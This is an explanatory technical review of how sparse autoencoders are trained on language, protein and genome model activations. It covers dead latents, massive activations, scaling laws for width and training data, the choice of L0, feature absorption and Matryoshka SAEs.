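Each transformation can be undone after reconstruction if the necessary values are saved, but the SAE is still trained on a loss computed from the transformed activations. With unit-length inputs, a 10% error adds the same amount to the loss whether the original vector was short or long.

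### Dimensions that are large on every token

In some layers, a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on all tokens. Simon and colleagues found that these can kill latents before training starts. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's initial encoder weight on that dimension is −0.01, the dimension contributes −10 to its pre-activation and the latent never fires, whereas a weight of +0.01 makes it fire on every token.

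For a latent with encoder vector **w** and zero biases, the pre-activation is

$$z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where **μ** is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token. To compare its size with that of the second, the team divides the length of **μ** by the length of **σ**, the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. Call this ratio s. For random encoder vectors of length 1 and roughly normal activations, the expected shares of dead latents are

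$$P(\text{always negative})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{s}\right),\qquad P(\text{never in top }k)\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{s}\right).$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. C is 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 tokens, and $t_k$ is 2.42 for 8,192 latents and k = 64. At s = 5, about 20% of latents are negative on every token, and 94% never reach the top k. At s = 15, these shares rise to 39% and 98%. The TopK approximation is accurate only when s is above about 3.

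The team measured dead latents at initialization in 454 layers of 19 language, image, protein and genome models. The ratio s had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of always-negative latents and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top k. They computed s after scaling every token's activation vector to the same length, because a few long vectors inflate **σ** and hide the constant offset. The formula overestimates the number of dead latents in layers where rare, extreme inputs push a latent above zero despite a strongly negative offset.

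The decoder bias can learn the mean during training, but slowly. In synthetic runs, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when s was at most 5. When s was 30 or more, it reached only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents stayed dead. Live latents learn the mean faster because a small change in an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is large. Once they reproduce the mean, little error remains to train the bias.

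The absolute size of the mean also matters. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, a protein model, both had s near 15 and started with about 98% dead latents. But the mean's length was about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. Dividing the dataset by a constant leaves s unchanged, so it can't prevent the initial deaths, but it might speed up recovery.

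### Centring and its limits

A better remedy is to set the decoder bias to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant term. On layer 24 of ESM3, this reduced the share of dead latents after training from about 75% to almost zero, while the AuxK loss reduced it only to 25%. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (73).

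The mean can be a bad centre when a few tokens have enormous activations. In layer 20 of the text encoder ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% of latents were dead at initialization without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 88.3%, while subtracting the geometric median, which extreme tokens barely affect, reduced it to zero. The mean and geometric median were nearly the same in 15 of the 19 models. The 2023 recipe initialized the decoder bias to the geometric median, but in April 2024 Anthropic initialized it to zero and stopped subtracting it before encoding.

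Centring also fails when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, because latents that point elsewhere can't reach the top k. In the genome model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 96% to 73%, and whitening reduced it to zero. Scaling each dimension to the same variance without rotating the activations left 49% dead. The team recommends whitening when the effective number of directions, a measure of how widely the variance is spread, is below about 2% of the vector's dimensions.

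The evidence is less worrying for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, though the models were small and the dictionaries had only 8,192 latents. An offset is also unlikely to explain why the share of dead latents on Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 2% to 65% as dictionaries grew, because those SAEs used a ReLU and the formula for always-negative latents doesn't depend on dictionary size.

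### Tokens with enormous activations

Massive activations are extreme values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their content. If one token in 100 lies 100 units from the mean and the others lie about 1 unit from it, that token accounts for 99% of the total variance.

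*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, measures the consequences in ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and 2,048 to 32,768 latents on the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and several random seeds. In these layers, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

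This makes the usual error measure misleading. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the normalized error is

$$E_{\text{total}}=w_1E_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)E_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs reproduce the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so their relative error on the remaining components is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported error, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

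PC1 also affects which latents seem important. The researchers ranked latents by how much the subject model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one. They counted a latent as shared if an SAE trained from another seed had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

| Subject model | Variance along PC1 | Reported error | Error outside PC1 | Shared, all latents | Shared, top 50 | Shared, top 50 with PC1 removed |
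|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The top latents change between seeds because different sets of latents can reconstruct the same input equally well. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the input is (6, 0). One latent with decoder vector (1, 0) can reproduce the input with an activation of 6. Two latents with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it with activations of 5 each, because their second entries cancel. When k is at least 2, the TopK objective doesn't favor either solution. But removing one latent of the pair leaves an error of (3, 4) or (3, −4), so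 that latent looks important even though another seed may use a different pair.

An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its activation of 6 is less than the pair's total of 10. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%. In a further comparison, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored at least 95% on all eight models. BatchTopK and a JumpReLU variant with scheduled thresholds had the same problem as TopK in the models with the most dominant PC1. Dropping L1 removed one cause of shrinkage, but it also removed a pressure that made these latents reproducible.

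### Removing the main direction

The study's remedy is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back at inference. This requires one extra number per token. It made the top latents more reproducible and reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models tested. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

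Removing PC1 raised automated interpretability scores for the top latents on GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but lowered them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It changed average sparse probing accuracy by less than one percentage point. For an existing SAE, researchers can instead leave latents aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This excluded at most 4% of live latents and raised sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

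With 64 coefficients each, whitening reduced Qwen's error outside PC1 by 39.4%, and removing PC1 reduced it by 37.6%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, while removing PC1 lowered it. Centring and normalizing each token, much as in the GPT-4 work, raised Qwen's error outside PC1 from 32% to 47%. This error was measured after converting the reconstructions back to the original scale, where small relative errors on tokens with enormous activations become large. Whitening may also help in ways that reconstruction error doesn't measure. Delisle and Tan cite Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that it improved sparse probing despite worse reconstruction.

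### Dropping tokens from the training data

Many teams avoid massive activations by excluding some tokens. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections exclude start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Qwen Scope removes activations of extreme length, though its developers don't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on two of its layers. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from over 99% to about 3%.

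Dropping only the first token works for some models:

| Subject model | PC1's share, all tokens | Without the first token | Without any special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The result can also depend on how researchers prepare the text. Without a start marker, dropping Llama's first token reduces PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. Passage length also affects the result because first tokens make up a larger share of short passages. For a public SAE on Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% in passages of 128 tokens and 33% in passages of 2,049. The study's main experiments used passages of at most 128 tokens, so they may overstate the problem for SAEs trained on long texts.

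An SAE trained without extreme tokens can't reconstruct them. On GPT-2, filtering out activations more than 10 times the median length slightly reduced the error on the remaining tokens. But when the SAE's output replaced the activations on all tokens, the prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained without filtering. Researchers who filter during training should therefore leave the excluded tokens' activations unchanged when they insert the SAE into the model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering also raised the reconstruction error on ordinary tokens, from 28% to 34% outside PC1.

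Choosing training activations to be as far apart as possible favors long vectors. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with random sampling. Random samples gave SAEs that better preserved the predictions of Gemma 2 2B, but the spread-out samples gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons across three subject models.

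### Model size, family and layer

Small models can also have massive activations. PC1 explains about 97% of the variance in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Its share is lower in both Gemma models than in any other model for which the study reports it. Sharing among the top 50 latents is also nearly the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, at 39.5% and 38%. Within the Pythia family, PC1's share rises from 82% at 70 million parameters to 93% at 160 million, then changes little up to 6.9 billion.

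Outlier dimensions also depend more on model family than on model size. In the layers where centring helped least, 82% of latents were dead at initialization in the protein model ESM2-35M and 98% in ESM2-3B, compared with 4% in Pythia-70M and 10% in Pythia-410M.

Layers of the same model can differ as much as model families do. In ESM3, the share of dead latents after training ranges from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, its share stays below about 5% at every layer, so the dominant direction develops as the language model trains.

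## Choosing width, learning rate and training length as dictionaries grow

Researchers can try many settings on a small SAE and keep the best. On GPT-2 small, for example, Gao and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and L1 coefficient for their ReLU SAEs. A sweep like that is impractical for an SAE as large as the one they trained on GPT-4. That SAE had 128 times as many latents as the small-model SAEs that Anthropic described in April 2024, and trained on about 49 times as many tokens. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so the GPT-4 run took over 6,000 times as much compute as one of Anthropic's, even ignoring any difference in the length of the activation vectors.

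Researchers instead run the sweep on smaller SAEs and extrapolate. They look for a power law, a relationship in which every doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. If doubling the compute lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.36, a power law predicts 0.324 after the next doubling. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which researchers can extend to sizes they have not tried.

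### Dividing a compute budget

The same compute budget can train 1 million latents for 400,000 steps or 4 million for 100,000. The SAE misses features if it has too few latents and learns them badly if it trains for too few steps.

In April 2024, Anthropic studied how best to divide compute between the number of latents and the number of training steps, using SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. The team varied both, held the learning rate and batch size fixed, and compared runs by their training loss with an L1 coefficient of 5. Other weightings of error and sparsity gave similar trends.

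Templeton and colleagues used this method to plan their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. When each compute budget was divided optimally between latents and steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The optimal numbers of latents and steps also rose as power laws, with latents rising somewhat faster. The two exponents must add up to 1, because compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. If the exponents were 0.55 for latents and 0.45 for steps, 100 times as much compute would allow 12.6 times as many latents and 7.9 times as many steps, so each latent would get about 37% less training data.

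The team then tried several learning rates at the best settings for different compute budgets. The best learning rate also fell roughly as a power law in compute. For the Sonnet runs, they extrapolated this trend, tried a narrow range around the prediction, and kept the rate with the lowest loss. They also used the scaling analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent SAE, but 65% of its latents still ended up dead.

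### Training until the error stops falling

Gao and colleagues studied the compute-limited approach too, but they also trained SAEs to convergence, meaning until the error had almost stopped falling. Training to convergence shows the best reconstruction their method can reach at a given width, regardless of how much compute it takes. In practice, they recommend a training length between the two.

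For a dictionary of n latents, they found two rules:

- The largest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n.
- The number of tokens needed to converge grows as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4.

Going from 1 million to 16 million latents multiplies n by 16, so the learning rate must fall by a factor of √16 = 4. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence rises by a factor of $16^{0.65}$, or about 6. If the smaller SAE converges after 10 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0002, the larger one converges after about 61 billion at 0.00005, and total compute rises about 97-fold.

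These figures are consistent with Anthropic's finding that width should grow faster than training length, although the two teams asked different questions. The learning-rate rules are also compatible. If tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, so a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls as compute to the power −0.3.

The best learning rate depends on when training will stop. For SAEs trained to convergence, it was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget, so a rate tuned on short runs would be too high for a long one.

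The token rule can't hold indefinitely. In the example, each latent in the wider SAE is active on only 38% as many training tokens as in the narrower one, and Gao and colleagues point out that this number would eventually approach zero. The individual fits are also noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates. They could not test the rule on their 16-million-latent SAE because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

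### The error that width does not remove

Gao and colleagues combined the effects of width and sparsity in one formula for the normalized error of converged TopK SAEs on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

For k = 32, this simplifies to

$$L(n)\approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20 .$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not depend on n and is called the irreducible loss. The formula gives these errors:

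| Active latents per token | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, a dictionary 16 times as wide removes about a third of the reducible error but only a sixth of the total. Halving the reducible error would take about 70 times as many latents. Raising k from 32 to 128 in the smaller dictionary lowers the error more than making the dictionary 16 times as wide, but it also makes the description less sparse. The formula applies only when k is far below the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

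The team had not expected an irreducible term, but adding one substantially improved the fits. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can approximate only very slowly as it widens. "Irreducible" here means that the error barely falls over the widths the team tested, since an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything.

Some of this error may have structure that a sum of a few fixed directions captures poorly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into features missing from the dictionary, linear error and nonlinear error. New SAEs learned the nonlinear error less well than the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a wider dictionary would find. Choosing better activations for a trained SAE reduced the nonlinear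 error only slightly.

Curvature is one possible source of the error that remains in wide SAEs. A model may represent a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. Any combination of k decoder vectors lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions, so a small set of latents can match a curved surface only approximately. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 synthetic surfaces, using TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents and k = 32. A surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

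### Other subject models and other layers

A scaling law fitted on one subject model may not carry over to a larger one. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each doubling of width removed a smaller share of the error.

The benefit of extra width also depends on the layer. The GPT-4 law comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. Zaher and colleagues fitted a similar law to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 50, the benefit of width started high in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum in the middle, and peaked again near the depth OpenAI used. The exponent there was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value, 0.181. Someone who used the GPT-4 law to plan a middle-layer SAE would therefore probably overestimate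 the benefit of extra latents.

The per-layer exponents are rough. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate an irreducible term, and the wider SAEs had different training budgets. A layer where much of the error is irreducible will seem to benefit less from width even if its reducible error falls just as fast.

### Schedules, gradient clipping and batch size

Scaling laws supply the width, the peak learning rate and the number of steps. A recipe also has to specify how the settings change during a run. Anthropic published defaults in April 2024 and January 2025:

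| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Vectors per batch | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Rise of λ from zero | First 5% of training | Whole run |
| Learning-rate decay | To zero over the last 20% | To zero over the last 20% |
| Maximum gradient length | 1 | 1 |

**Penalty warm-up** helps to prevent dead latents, but stretching it over the whole run means that a scaling study needs a separate run for each training length. Halfway through, the penalty coefficient λ is only half its final value, so the loss at that point doesn't show what a run of half the length would have achieved.

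**Learning-rate decay** lets the weights settle. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the best solution because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules, found no consistent reduction in the tokens needed to converge, and kept the rate constant. They used a moving average of the weights with a coefficient of 0.999 (roughly the last 1,000 steps), which also smooths out these movements and allowed slightly higher learning rates.

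**Gradient clipping** limits the effect of an unusual batch. With a maximum length of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction. Gao and colleagues needed clipping on GPT-4 to prevent divergence at higher learning rates, but did not use it on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected the loss for a fixed compute budget but had little effect at convergence. Anthropic thought a better initialization might make clipping unnecessary.

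**Batch size** mainly affects training speed. A larger batch lets more processors share each step, but above a critical size the extra data barely reduces the number of steps. Anthropic believed its batches were below that size in both years. Larger batches also give less noisy gradients and so usually allow higher learning rates, which may partly explain the fourfold increase in 2025. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per batch in most experiments. On GPT-2 small, batch size hardly changed the error at convergence once they had adjusted the other settings, but it mattered for compute-limited runs.

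Large batches can also make Adam's updates to rare latents too small. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 appears about once in 24 batches of 4,096 tokens, but about 1.3 times per batch of 131,072. Training averages the gradient over the batch, so in the larger batch that latent's gradient is tiny. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. If a latent's average gradient is 8 × 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻⁸, a common default, the update is less than half the size it would be without ε. Gao and colleagues therefore lowered ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many runs, and further in some of the largest.

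### Whether loss is the right thing to extrapolate

All these laws predict loss or reconstruction error, while researchers want latents that help them understand the model. Anthropic found that SAEs with a low loss at its chosen L1 coefficient tended to have interpretable latents, but warned that this relationship may break down at sufficient scale. SAEs that a scaling law based on loss would rate as nearly equal can also differ greatly in sparsity. In one case, training half as many latents for twice as long used the same compute and changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, but lowered L0 by 30%.

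Gao and colleagues object to comparing errors across widths at all, and call compute-optimal training "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. In a wider dictionary, each active latent can convey more information. Identifying one latent out of 1 million takes 20 bits, and one out of 16 million takes 24, so with k = 32 the wider SAE can use up to 128 more bits to describe each token. Some of its lower error comes from these extra bits, even if its latents are no more meaningful. The objection is strongest when researchers use loss to choose the width. Comparing learning rates or training lengths by loss is much fairer once the width and k are fixed.

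A wider SAE may reach a lower loss without finding many more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a wider SAE adds rarer features. But if a common feature varies along a curve, the SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents along that curve, each covering a shorter stretch.

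Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with m latents is proportional to $m^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with n latents finds grows only as

$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features. The loss still followed a smooth power law, so the scaling curve would not reveal the shortfall.

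Nobody knows whether this happens in language models, because researchers can't measure α or β directly. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, dozens of latents kept lowering the loss. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss levelled off early. If real features vary in strength like this, the problem may be minor.

### How much training data is enough

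In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues tested how SAEs change with the amount of training data. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, except on Qwen3-8B, where all had 65,536. SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens were competitive with a reference trained on 500 million.

The team also checked whether the smaller runs learned the same latents as the reference. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, first by encoder vector and then by decoder vector. A latent counted as recovered if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

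| Training tokens | Loss recovered (16,384 latents, k = 80) | Same partner in both pairings | Recovered latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 98.7% | Reference | Reference |

The SAE trained on 5 million tokens harms the model's predictions about 60% more than the reference SAE does, because it leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered and the reference leaves 1.3%. At 50 million tokens the difference is only about 15%. Reporting these results as loss recovered makes the gap at 5 million tokens look small (97.9% against 98.7%), so reconstruction seems nearly finished by then.

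The latents take much longer to settle. The share of recovered BatchTopK latents also rose on the other models, from 1.1% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 1.7% to 14.9% on Pythia-160M. ReLU latents were easier to recover, at 28.4% and 47.3% on Gemma 2 2B. More data did not consistently improve automated interpretability scores. In ReLU SAEs on Gemma, it made feature absorption worse, meaning that other latents more often took over part of a concept from its main latent.

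The recovery figures have no upper limit to be compared with, since even two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would not match perfectly. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. Different starting weights would make matching indices unlikely and would probably lower recovery.

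It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from shorter training. The paper says that every run had the same number of optimization steps and that training used each activation once, but these can't both be true at a fixed batch size.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the two quantities a month later. They fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were distinct, repeating the rest. Their main experiment used 96 BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. With 1.28 billion training tokens in total, they recorded the smallest tested number of distinct tokens that came within 0.005 of the best share of variance explained:

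| Dictionary width | Distinct tokens needed | Best share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 72.0% |

The number of distinct tokens required doubled with each doubling of width, staying near 1,200 per latent. Gao and colleagues found that the total training tokens needed, a different measure, grew more slowly with width, as $n^{0.65}$. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 also doubled the distinct-token requirement for three of the four widths in runs with 640 million tokens.

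To describe the value of repeated data, Koriagin and colleagues convert U distinct tokens, each repeated R times after its first use, into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

$R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If $R^*$ is 10, using 40 million tokens 16 times is worth about 350 million fresh tokens instead of 640 million. The fitted $R^*$ falls by about 31% with each doubling of width, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

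Total training length still matters for wide dictionaries. Increasing training from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised the variance explained by 1.4 percentage points at 16,000 latents and by 4.7 points at 128,000. A law fitted to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the widest one well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately with fewer tokens, when the widest dictionary had not finished training. The learning rate may have contributed, because every width used the same peak rate, whereas the 1/√n rule would have set the widest dictionary's rate 2.8 times lower than the narrowest's.

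## Whether a better recipe finds better features

Most comparisons so far rank recipes by reconstruction error at the same L0, but lower error is not the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide SAE, which could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

A finite dictionary can have the same problem. Suppose every input shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colors. Twenty latents, one for each color and each shape, can reconstruct every input exactly with an L0 of 2, but a hundred latents, one for each combination, can do it with an L0 of 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favors a "red triangle" latent even if the subject model handles color and shape separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem feature composition.

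### Probes and explanations in the GPT-4 work

Gao and colleagues tested whether their SAEs had latents for concepts that a good dictionary should contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they trained a simple classifier on each latent separately and recorded the lowest loss.

On GPT-2 small, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and generally beat it on this test too. Wider dictionaries also generally did better. Raising k improved results at first, but they were worse at k = 512, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens.

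The token patterns from the Neuron to Graph method described latents best when the dictionary was wide and few latents were active. Raising k, the number of active latents, made these descriptions worse, but it improved the probe results and concentrated the effect of removing a latent on fewer output tokens.

Probes cover only the concepts that researchers thought to label. Explanation scores can reward descriptions that are too broad. In one earlier study, a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. This scoring problem gets worse as dictionaries widen and latents become more specific.

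### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that lower error can be a sign of worse latents. Suppose features A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always appear with strength 1. Half the tokens contain only A, the other half contain both, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. A latent that points exactly along A has a squared error of 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. A latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes the two features, but its errors are 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.2, so training favors it.

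The researchers showed this in a toy model with five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, they picked up a negative component instead. Most concepts in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

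In the larger toy model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. The paper also proves that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

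Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct latents, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, because the SAE could not fully unlearn the mixtures it had already learned. This may be another advantage of raising a sparsity penalty gradually, since L0 then falls to its final value.

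Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so the researchers looked for the L0 with the best sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks. They used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. Performance peaked near an L0 of 200, well above the L0 of many public SAEs, on both layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B.

The paper also proposes a way to check L0 without labelled data, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors. This similarity rises sharply when L0 is too low, because many latents then share components of the same features. On Gemma 2 2B it is nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at choosing an exact one.

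### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort latents when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder vector includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent's contribution strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had little effect after the researchers took that direction out of the decoder vector.

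The team calls this feature absorption. To see why training favors it, let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" be (0, 1), so the word "short" has the activation (1, 1). Two latents, one for each direction, reproduce it with an L0 of 2 and a total activation of 2. A single latent along (1, 1) reproduces it with an L0 of 1 and a total activation of about 1.41. Absorption therefore reduces both L0 and L1 penalties, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the k places for another latent.

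Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, which divides a general latent into recognizable parts, such as one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. Absorption leaves a latent with unexpected exceptions, making it a poor detector, which is a problem for researchers who want to use latents to monitor a model for deception.

Absorption can occur even in a toy SAE trained on four perpendicular features. The SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

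Their results also complicate the case for an L0 of 200. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, latents in low-L0 SAEs missed many words that began with the right letter, while those in high-L0 SAEs fired on many words that began with the wrong one. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The two results need not conflict, since these SAEs used JumpReLU and the test covered only first letters. Still, the best L0 seems to depend on the task.

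### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues change the loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, and the last term is the AuxK loss. The early latents appear in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general features. Later latents can add detail, but reconstructions from shorter prefixes don't include them.

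In the example above, suppose the shortest prefix contains only the "starts with S" latent. If this latent fires on "short", the prefix outputs (1, 0) and has an error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the feature, the prefix outputs (0, 0) and has an error of 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the total loss is 1 + 2λ without absorption and 2 + λ with it, so absorption raises the loss when λ is below 1. Under the ordinary loss, the totals are 2λ and λ, so absorption always lowers the total.

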